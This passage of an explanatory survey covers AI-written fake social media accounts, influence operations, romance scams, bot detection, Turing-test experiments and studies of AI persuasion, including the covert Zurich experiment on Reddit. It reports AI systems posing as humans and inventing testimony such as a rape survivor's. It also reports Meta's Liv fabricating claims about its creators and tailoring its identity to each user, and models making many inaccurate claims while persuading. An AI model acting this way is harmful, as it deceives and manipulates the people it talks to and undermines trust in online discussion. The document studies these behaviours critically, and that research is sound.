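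Software that checks whether two texts have the same author can distinguish a model's imitation from the author's own writing. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that established methods detected the imitations when GPT-4o rewrote texts in the style of chosen authors. Gupta and Ishihara still consider the question open, because another study reported success rates of up to 78% for more elaborate impersonation attempts with downloadable models. They add that human readers may find imitations hard to detect.

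### Similar answers to open questions

In 2015, models gave dull replies because their decoding searched for the most probable one. Chat models draw their words at random, yet they still give similar answers to open questions. Jiang and colleagues measured this similarity in "Artificial Hivemind" and also found identical wording. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The match is less surprising because they share a developer, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, also shared whole phrases in their descriptions of a phone case. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models.

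Schaeffer and colleagues objected to how the study measured similarity and how it described its best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported two main groups of metaphors for time, the river and the weaver. But in a set of answers they shared with Schaeffer and colleagues, rivers made up 90.2% and weaving only 3.3%, alongside many other rare comparisons. Time was also among the least varied of 12 topics. If a model already produces the rare comparisons now and then, a better prompt can bring them out without retraining.

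Choices between fixed options can be even more uniform. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of separate requests returned the same one. In some cases, before scores were converted to probabilities, one option scored more than 14 points above the alternative, which made it over a million times as probable. Doubling the temperature would still leave it about 1,100 times as probable.

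### Verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, traced much of the sameness to the people who rate replies during training. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this preference, the reward that a model learns to pursue contains an extra term:

reward = true quality + α × log p(reply)

Here p(reply) is the probability the model assigned to the reply before instruction training, used to measure how typical the text is. A positive α means that raters favour typical text. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Typical answers still received higher marks for helpfulness, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model was used to measure typicality. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, though, because equally correct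 answers can differ in clarity.

Training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight β (beta). Among equally good replies, the result is:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the original model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a loom in 20%. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.15, γ (gamma) is 5. Raising each probability to the fifth power and rescaling gives about 92%, 7% and 1%. A mild preference among raters can turn a common answer into almost the only one, just as a temperature of 0.2 would.

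Verbalized sampling is a prompting method that partly avoids this effect. For example, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that every kind of request has its own most typical response. For a single joke, that is one very common joke, but for a set of jokes with probabilities, it is a spread closer to what the model learned before instruction training.

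In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic measure. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for several jokes at once brought nearly all of the benefit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on whether asking for probabilities adds much. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the right answers when asked for up to 100, and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

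The method also made simulated people more realistic. Zhang and colleagues gave models the personas of participants in an earlier experiment and had them respond to requests to donate to a children's charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations were closer to the real ones. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the original conversations, but its language was still more complex than the participants'.

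Raters' preferences probably explain only part of the sameness. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from one family of models at successive stages of training. It was 45.4% in the original model, 20.8% after training on sample conversations, and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss came before the preference training. Fortier, Chen and West likewise found that strong repetition appears as soon as a model can follow instructions.

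### Many accounts that share one model

Accounts that use the same model can post similar text without copying one another, because the model tends to answer a given request the same way. If Schaeffer and colleagues' results are a guide, about eight out of ten accounts asked for a metaphor about time would compare it to a river. The accounts that praised Narendra Modi with one identical sentence were easy to spot, but chat models more often repeat an idea in different words, which a reader who sees only one of the accounts is unlikely to notice.

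Giving every account its own persona may do less than expected to make the accounts differ. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) compared real answers to a music survey with those of simulated respondents. The simulated respondents liked too many kinds of music, whichever company's model produced them. OpenAI's model overstated the popularity of 10 of the 17 genres, Anthropic's 13 and DeepSeek's 14. For folk music, OpenAI's figure was 64 percentage points too high. The personas in a network could therefore differ in age, job and home town but still be improbably alike in liking folk and gospel.

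Accounts that mainly talk to each other could become even more alike. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the argument that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. It also cites an experiment in which instructions to debate made models' personas less stable, although debate might be expected to keep them distinct.

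## Fake accounts written by chat models, 2023 to 2025

ChatGPT made accounts like the GPT-3 bot on Reddit and GPT-4chan much easier to set up. From late 2022, anyone could generate fluent replies at little cost and use a prompt to give each account a persona. Networks of hundreds of these accounts appeared within months. Investigators have learned about them mainly from operators' mistakes, tips and AI companies' records, and each of these sources leaves large gaps.

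### The fox8 network

Researchers found one early network because its accounts posted ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT often used the phrase "as an AI language model" when it declined a request, and a bot that posts whatever the model returns will post its refusals too. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of the accounts probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT, as 76 in a sample of 100 seemed to. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. They picked out the 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and called the network fox8.

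The operator is unknown, and the websites' registration records hid the owner. The sites copied articles from outlets such as Vox and Forbes and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Only about 3% of the bots' tweets linked to these sites. Most of the hashtags the bots used most often were about cryptocurrency.

ChatGPT seems to have written original tweets and replies for the accounts, following the operator's instructions. The bots sometimes chatted with each other. The accounts' selfies came from Instagram and other websites. On average, 26% of an account's posts were original tweets, 36% were replies, and 38% were retweets or quotes. Most of the bots stayed fairly close to this mix, while human accounts varied much more. Yang and Menczer suspected that one program chose every account's actions at random, using the same probabilities for each account.

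The average account had 74 followers, about 14 of which were other fox8 bots. The study didn't count views, but the remaining 60 or so followers would be a small audience even if they were all real.

The refusals also give some idea of what the operator had asked for. In 81% of the 1,205 tweets in which the model revealed itself, it refused to write harmful or hateful content, and in 4% it refused other forbidden requests, such as requests for investment advice. Another 12% concerned things ChatGPT couldn't do, as in "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model I cannot browse Twitter".

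ChatGPT is more likely to refuse a request for abuse than a harmless one, so these figures don't show that the bots mostly posted abuse. For example, an operator might make 1,000 requests, 100 of them for abuse. If the model refused 40 of the abusive requests and 9 of the 900 harmless ones, about 82% of the refusals would concern abuse, although only 10% of the requests did.

The search was selective in the same way. All 1,140 accounts had posted the telltale phrase at least once, so the count leaves out any account in the network that never did, as well as every network whose operator read the text before posting it. Yang and Menczer thought fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg", since other operators might be more careful. That guess is reasonable, but a search for refusals can't show how many careful operators there were.

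Software struggled to detect the bots without this clue. Botometer, a program trained before ChatGPT came out, scores Twitter accounts from 0 (like a human) to 5 (like a bot), and it put nearly all of the bots below 2.5. GPTZero, which estimates the probability that a text is machine-written, gave values near zero even for tweets in which ChatGPT called itself an AI.

OpenAI's text detector was more promising, giving the bots' tweets an average score of 57.7 out of 100, compared with 48.6 for tweets by people. The researchers then used the score that best separated the two groups as a threshold for 1,986 random Twitter accounts, which labelled 815 of them as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors, and the word "amen" alone scored over 60.

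### A Russian bot farm

In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced a search of 968 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to court documents, a deputy editor-in-chief at the state broadcaster RT had organised the farm's development, and colleagues began buying its infrastructure in April 2022. In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT employees, had access to the bots.

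The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes Meliorator, the software behind the accounts. It stored each false identity as a "soul". The operator chose some of the soul's characteristics, and the program filled in the rest, including a location, political views and a biography. A "thought" was an action that one or more souls could carry out, such as liking a post or commenting with a video. Unlike a persona prompt, Meliorator's records also specified the character's actions.

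The accounts had different jobs, which they kept for as long as they existed:

- Accounts with full profiles, including AI-generated photos and a short statement of their politics, did most of the posting.
- Accounts with little more than a username mostly liked other posts.
- Accounts based on data collected from the web built up a following and repeated disinformation from other accounts.

It is unclear how much of the text came from a language model. The advisory calls Meliorator "AI-enhanced" and says it could adapt the subject and framing of a message to the type of account, but doesn't name a chat model. Most of the Justice Department's examples are videos of Vladimir Putin, including one, posted by a supposed resident of Minneapolis, in which he described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as "gifts" from Russian forces. The software could answer direct messages but usually didn't,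 because a conversation would have required real-time responses. Meliorator is therefore better evidence of how an operator can manage hundreds of characters than of how well they can hold a conversation.

The FBI found the network without relying on the text the bots posted. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* reports that another US government agency tipped off the FBI, which then obtained the email addresses of suspect accounts from X. Many of the addresses used unfamiliar domains, which the FBI traced through a chain of linked email accounts to the phone number of one of the RT employees. X had already suspended many of the bots and then suspended the rest.

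The accounts posed as people of several nationalities and posted about at least seven countries, but there is little sign that many people read them. The account of the supposed Minneapolis resident had 23 followers. The FBI gave no audience figures for the other accounts, so this one may not be typical.

### Influence as a service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments in the voice and language of each account's character, and wrote prompts for image generators. It also decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. For example, it might have had one character comment on a post about gas prices and another ignore it, depending on their politics and what the client wanted.

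Each character had a structured record of its traits, its past interactions and the themes it was promoting. A program can use such a record to supply the model with what a character has said before, whereas BlenderBot had kept nothing from one conversation to the next.

People still chose the clients, the characters and the political aims, unlike in some of the operations that AI agents ran in 2026. The Hacker News (2025) lists the narratives in at least four campaigns. Some accounts praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation, while others supported Kenyan politicians or Albanian figures. Anthropic thought the narratives resembled those of state-backed campaigns but couldn't confirm a link to any government.

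The company found the network with software that summarises large numbers of conversations with Claude and looks for patterns of misuse. It could therefore see the instructions and decisions behind the posts, which Yang and Menczer had to infer. It then banned the operator.

No post went viral, and the operator seems to have preferred moderate opinions and long-term contact to virality. Anthropic states that the network "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts, which would average hundreds per bot, but it is unclear from this phrase how many of those people replied or changed their minds.

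An AI company's records also have gaps because they cover only its own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit reports on secret online campaigns. The reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the organisation's own computers. OpenAI searched for the campaigns online and found matching posts, but ChatGPT did not appear to have written them. If the user had edited the reports by hand, OpenAI might not have known about the operation.

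### Quantity, quality and reach

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network analysis company Graphika, reviewed nine influence operations that used AI and found that AI had mainly made them faster and larger. Researchers had expected language models to make such operations more convincing as well as cheaper, but the content was mostly poor. A Russian network called CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and some of its articles still contained the instructions given to the model. Falsos Amigos, a network very likely based in China, reworded articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN but left the CGTN logo on some of the pictures.

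The case most like fox8 is Sneer Review, where ChatGPT wrote both short posts and the comments under them. Graphika later saw accounts using the same tactic to support China in some campaigns and attack it in others. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that a contractor was probably working for several clients. The accounts got almost no attention from outside the network.

Much of the other evidence in "Cheap Tricks" concerns websites, videos and cartoons. An awkward synthetic newsreader is weak evidence of how well a model can write a two-line reply. Investigators had already caught the operations in all nine cases, so the sample probably contains too many clumsy operators, as fox8 did. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy accept that sophisticated state campaigns still exist, but report seeing no compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale campaign powered by AI.

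Their finding of limited reach also depends on how reach is measured. CopyCop's posts got very few reactions, but the French government agency that tracks foreign interference judged the operation very visible. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers but few comments that seemed to come from real people.

The reach of replies is especially hard to judge from likes and reposts, since people reading the original post can see them too. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, studied 686 bots on X that posted only replies. Most of the political replies supported Republican candidates in the US elections. As with fox8, text generated by the model exposed the network. The accounts made over 130,000 posts, which received 3,131 likes, or roughly one for every 42 posts, and 2,453 reposts. But a typical post got several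 dozen views. At 30 views each, the posts would have received about 3.9 million views in total, though many of these would be repeat views by the same people.

The bots never replied to people who answered them. Like yard signs, they made a candidate's support look larger to people who came across a discussion. Linvill and Warren thought the operator was probably American and too well organised to be a lone enthusiast.

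OpenAI's report describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers had over 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers had 57. This is only one batch, but the texts had the same origin, so audience size explains the difference in views much better than writing quality does.

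Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, later reached a different conclusion from Graphika about why operators use AI. It trained software to identify pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X and examined their posts from 2024 to 2026. It concluded that the operators were probably using AI to improve their content rather than to post more. The contractor looked for accounts that nobody had yet attributed to an operation, which may explain part of the difference. However, its software may have mistaken sincere supporters of Russia or China for fake accounts.

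### Romance scams

Romance scammers need more sustained contact than propagandists do, because they have to keep a stranger talking until the stranger pays. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a scam it named "Date Bait", very likely run from Cambodia, that divided this work between a chatbot and human staff.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media adverts for a fake dating agency, aimed at Indonesian men interested in luxury. The adverts led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram, where human operators and automated replies continued the conversation. Eventually a "mentor", a staff member who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, pressed the man to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks. Before cutting off contact, the scammers invented fees to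 extract one more large payment, which they called the "kill".

"Date Bait" could leave the first part of the conversation to software, unlike the corporate cyborgs of 2010, but people still took over to get the money. The operation also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and to write daily reports on the victims.

Some users were open with the model, including one who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and a customer who was connecting the scam's software to OpenAI's models.

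The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure, and staff who report to a supervisor have reason to exaggerate. The amounts in OpenAI's report also need checking, since it converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000 instead of about $1,200.

Another Cambodian operation used ChatGPT for romance scams alongside fake investments, gambling and police impersonation. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

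### Meta's AI characters

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran its own AI accounts and labelled them as AI. In 2023 it introduced 28 characters that had profiles, pictures and posts and could chat with users. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reports that they stopped posting in April 2024 because users almost universally ignored them. At least one seems to have continued a little longer, as Gizmodo found a post from 25 June about the joys of road trips. It had 13 likes on Instagram and 192 on Facebook, where many of the comments were spam.

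The characters became notorious only after most people had forgotten them. In late December 2024, a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". Users then looked for examples and found the old profiles, some of which could still chat.

Most of the anger centred on Liv, whose profile described a "proud Black queer momma of two". Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, asked Liv who had created it. The bot answered that its creators were mostly white and included no Black people, according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025). A chat model can make up facts about its developers as easily as about anything else, but many readers took the answer as a confession.

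Liv's account of its background was no more reliable. Fortune (2025) reported that it presented itself as Black to Attiah but as Italian American to a white friend of hers. When Attiah asked about this, Liv said that it had started with a "false backstory" and that talking to her had made it claim its "actual identity". Its answers seem to have depended on who was asking, which made the old problem of inconsistency offensive as well as odd.

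The accounts were labelled and users knew that Liv was software, but they still objected to a company inventing a Black woman to encourage people to spend time on its platforms. Some called this "digital blackface". *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) also mentions complaints about sloppy images and about the bots lying in chats. XiaoIce's users had chosen to talk to a chatbot, but Meta's characters had profiles among those of real people, and users found that they couldn't block them.

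Meta removed the remaining profiles on 3 January 2025, citing the blocking problem, which it called a bug. It kept its plan to bring more AI characters to its platforms.

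## Experiments on whether people notice and are persuaded, 2024 to 2026

Most of the fake accounts that investigators exposed had few readers, and nobody asked those readers what they thought. Experiments can directly test how well a chat model passes as human and how well it changes people's minds. A bot can do one without the other. James M. Titus, the cat-loving bot of 2011, passed as human with some Twitter users without arguing for anything, and a model can persuade someone who has recognised it as a machine.

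### A Turing test with and without a persona

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human. If judges can't reliably identify the person, the machine passes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. Judges chatted with the person and the machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human.

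Every language model was prompted to convince the judge that it was human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also played with a persona added to the prompt, that of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world. The table shows how often judges picked the machine, rather than the person, as the human.

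| Machine | Students | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%. The model and its goal stayed the same, so it could already write like a person, but telling it to seem human wasn't enough to make it do so. Without a character to play, it probably stayed too close to its default style, that of a well-informed assistant.

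The judges' habits help explain why the persona mattered so much. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style as the reason for their choices. Judges who chose a partner because the partner didn't know something were right unusually often, and the persona prompt had instructed the model not to know too much.

Jones and Bergen doubt that style explains the whole result, since the machine had to seem more human than a real person to win each game. But if judges go mainly by style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person who writes carefully. The researchers had also picked this prompt as the best of five in earlier trials, so a typical persona would probably do worse.

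The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human nearly three times out of four. If they had been unable to tell the partners apart, they would have picked it half the time, so they must have noticed differences and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Some made the same mistake with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, choosing it because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. Regular use of chatbots made no consistent difference to a judge's accuracy.

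### People and bots on the same server

People on a social platform don't know how many bots are around them, unlike the judge in a Turing test, who knows that exactly one partner is a machine. Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024), in *LLMs Among Us*, recreated this uncertainty on their own server running Mastodon, free software for social networks. They gave ten personas to each of three models (GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat), for 30 bots in total. Over three rounds of four days each, the bots and 36 human participants discussed news about world politics. Some students took part twice, so the 36 participants were 26 different people.

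After each round, participants ticked the accounts on a list that they believed were bots. They classified only 42% of the accounts correctly. The list contained half of the bots and half of the people, or about 15 bots and 6 people, given an average of 12 people per round. Ticking every account would therefore have scored about 71%, and ticking none about 29%. Participants ticked 21% to 25% of each model's bots, and their score was low mainly because they expected to find so few. Bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 responses, according to *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), a follow-up study that used the same discussions.

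Like the bots, the human participants had to comment as assigned personas, which were written in the same format as the bots' prompts. This probably made the bots harder to identify than they would be among people speaking for themselves.

The choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. Participants were scored from 0 to 100 on how well they identified bots without mistaking people for bots. Scores ranged from 31 to 36 across the three models, but from 13 to 59 across the ten personas. A cheerful, joking persona aimed at young voters was the easiest to spot, while a freelance journalist and a young woman who wrote about the environment were the hardest. The exact ranking is unreliable because there were so few accounts per persona, but the wide spread is consistent with Jones and Bergen's result.

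Participants said they had looked for perfect grammar, repeated sentence structures and too many emojis and hashtags. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who judged model-written Reddit discussions found the bots too polite, too formal and too ready to agree, and said the discussions lacked the swearing and personal stories of real threads.

### What a classifier can detect

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) used software instead of human judges. Nine downloadable models wrote one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky (a smaller, similar network) and a Reddit politics forum, imitating the users who had originally replied. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of model and human replies and tested it on other replies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

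When the models had a description of the user's persona, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Pagan and colleagues then adapted the models to the users in several other ways and had a program pick the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies. The classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

Pagan and colleagues' persona descriptions alone made the replies no harder to detect, and sometimes easier. A persona had made a large difference in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, but their prompt gave precise instructions on how to write, and they had chosen it for its effect on people. Pagan and colleagues' descriptions summarized a user's interests and manner, and a program measured their effect.

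To find out what gave the models away, the researchers trained a second classifier that used only features a program can count or score. They also compared how often models and people used words from 194 categories, such as emotions and social relationships. The main differences were:

- **Hostility.** A score for how toxic a text is was among the most useful features for nearly every model on all three platforms. Human judges' complaints about politeness suggest that the models were too mild.
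- **Emotion.** In the comparison of word categories, the models differed from people in how often they expressed feelings such as optimism and affection.
- **Habits of the platform.** On X, the number of hashtags and emojis was a strong clue. Adapting the models to the users largely removed it.
- **Word length.** This became the most useful feature after the models had been adapted.

The adapted models sounded more like the users but were less likely to say what the users had said. Pagan and colleagues measured how close each reply was in meaning to the real one, on a scale where 1 means identical. On Reddit, the median fell from 0.25 to 0.20 as the replies became harder to detect, and it also fell on the other two platforms. The researchers suggest that when a model imitates a person's general manner, the message it is answering has less influence on the reply. In a hypothetical case, a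 model imitating a sarcastic user might answer a complaint about a cancelled train with "lol classic", when the real user had explained how to get a refund.

The figures in Pagan and colleagues' paper suggest that human-like style and accurate meaning are closer to unrelated than opposed, although the paper describes them as competing goals. For each post, one program picked the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies and another picked the one closest in meaning to the real reply. They chose the same candidate 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. On Reddit, picking for style left the median similarity in meaning at 0.19, almost the same as with no picking, while picking for meaning raised it to 0.36. Selecting for one quality therefore gives a roughly average result on the other. Like BLEU, the similarity score penalises good replies that differ from the real one.

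### Why people miss what software finds

People and classifiers work from different evidence. A judge in a Turing test reads a few lines and compares them with a personal idea of how machines write. A classifier trains on thousands of replies labeled as human or machine, so it can use a small difference in average word length that no reader would notice in one sentence. It also avoids the judges' mistake with GPT-4.5. If a model's messages are shorter and more casual than people's, a judge may think a human wrote them, while a classifier learns from the labels to associate that style with the model.

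In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), a simple classifier that saw single sentences recognised 67% of the machine-written ones, more than human judges did after reading whole conversations. But a classifier's advantage depends on having labelled examples from the model that wrote the text, and operators of fake accounts don't provide them.

Neither result covers the best current models. GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, and eight of Pagan and colleagues' nine models had 4 to 8 billion parameters. The ninth had 70 billion and was no harder to detect than the best small one, so greater size alone may not make a model undetectable.

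### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without telling the forum's users. They described the results in a short abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

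The team randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised one, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers fine-tuned a model on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, a language model chose the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content before it went online.

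Some of the accounts posed as people whose backgrounds suited their arguments, including a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care abroad. These examples come from the moderators' announcement, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. The announcement lists 13 accounts that were still active and mentions others that Reddit had already removed for breaking its terms of service.

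| Kind of reply | Won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Fine-tuned on past winners | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Written by other users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling users would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They complained to the university and asked for an apology and for the results to stay unpublished. They also objected that the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics commission, which had approved arguments based on values. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded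 copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed.

The ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter checks, including coordination with communities before future experiments. But it judged that the risks to users were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university still stood by its approval when the moderators made the affair public in late April.

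That position later changed. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said it would investigate how it had assessed the project. It also said the researchers had themselves decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

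The study doesn't support the conclusion, implied by the abstract's figures, that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The team left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted, and a poster's decision to delete may have depended on how the discussion went. The human figure also comes from ordinary direct replies, including hasty ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates. The researchers partly addressed this second problem by comparing the AI accounts with individual regulars. Even among users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, the personalised replies ranked in the 98th percentile.

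The invented identities are a harder problem to correct for, because the figures mix the effect of the models' reasoning with the effect of false testimony. The models could claim to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor whenever the argument called for one, which an honest person can't do. The abstract omits these identities. A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion, since it comes from someone who asked to be challenged, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted.

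The abstract also reports that users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments, though some may have kept their suspicions to themselves. In their announcement, the moderators assured people that discussing the fake accounts there wouldn't break the forum's Rule 3, which suggests that such accusations were normally unwelcome.

### How much personalisation adds

The comparison between personalised and generic replies is sounder, because the team randomly assigned posts to receive one or the other. The gap was only 1.2 percentage points, or about two deltas with roughly 160 posts in each group.

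Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested personalisation on 900 people who had signed up for an experiment. Each spent about ten minutes debating a topic such as school uniforms against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

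When GPT-4 had personal data about participants, their odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who had no data. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time when they weren't equally persuasive. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, a difference that could have been chance. Personal data didn't measurably help human debaters.

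Because of a calculation error, the paper originally stated that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. The best estimate is still a 48.7% increase in the odds, but the confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%, so the experiment was too small to settle whether personal data helped.

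The experiment showed that a model can persuade people without passing as human. Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI in about three out of four debates, but did no better than chance at recognising human opponents. Those who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's side. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed their opponent was one because it argued well.

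*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a small but clear effect of personalisation. In the study, 76,977 British adults who had given informed consent discussed political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

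| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (downloadable models only) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

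Hackenburg and colleagues tried personalisation based on people's demographic details, their existing opinions and their stated reasons for those opinions, but none of these added more than a point. Earlier experiments had found more support for personalisation. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were significantly more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile. But those experiments had 1,788 participants in total, and a psychological profile may be more useful to a persuader than someone's age or party.

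Factual claims persuaded people better than personal details did, but many of the claims were wrong. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

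All these figures come from models released by early 2025, and from conversations of a kind that a social bot would rarely have. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid and talked for nine minutes on average. In one of the experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. A bot's single reply under a stranger's post is much closer to the written message. The researchers doubt that many people would keep up a long political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

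## Accounts run by AI agents, 2026

The software in the r/changemyview experiment wrote the replies, but a researcher read each one before it was posted. During 2026, some operators removed this review. They connected language models to tools for running social media accounts, creating AI agents that could take a long series of actions by themselves. The first reports of such campaigns worried US officials, though people still did much of the work in most of the year's well-documented operations.

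### What an agent adds to a text generator

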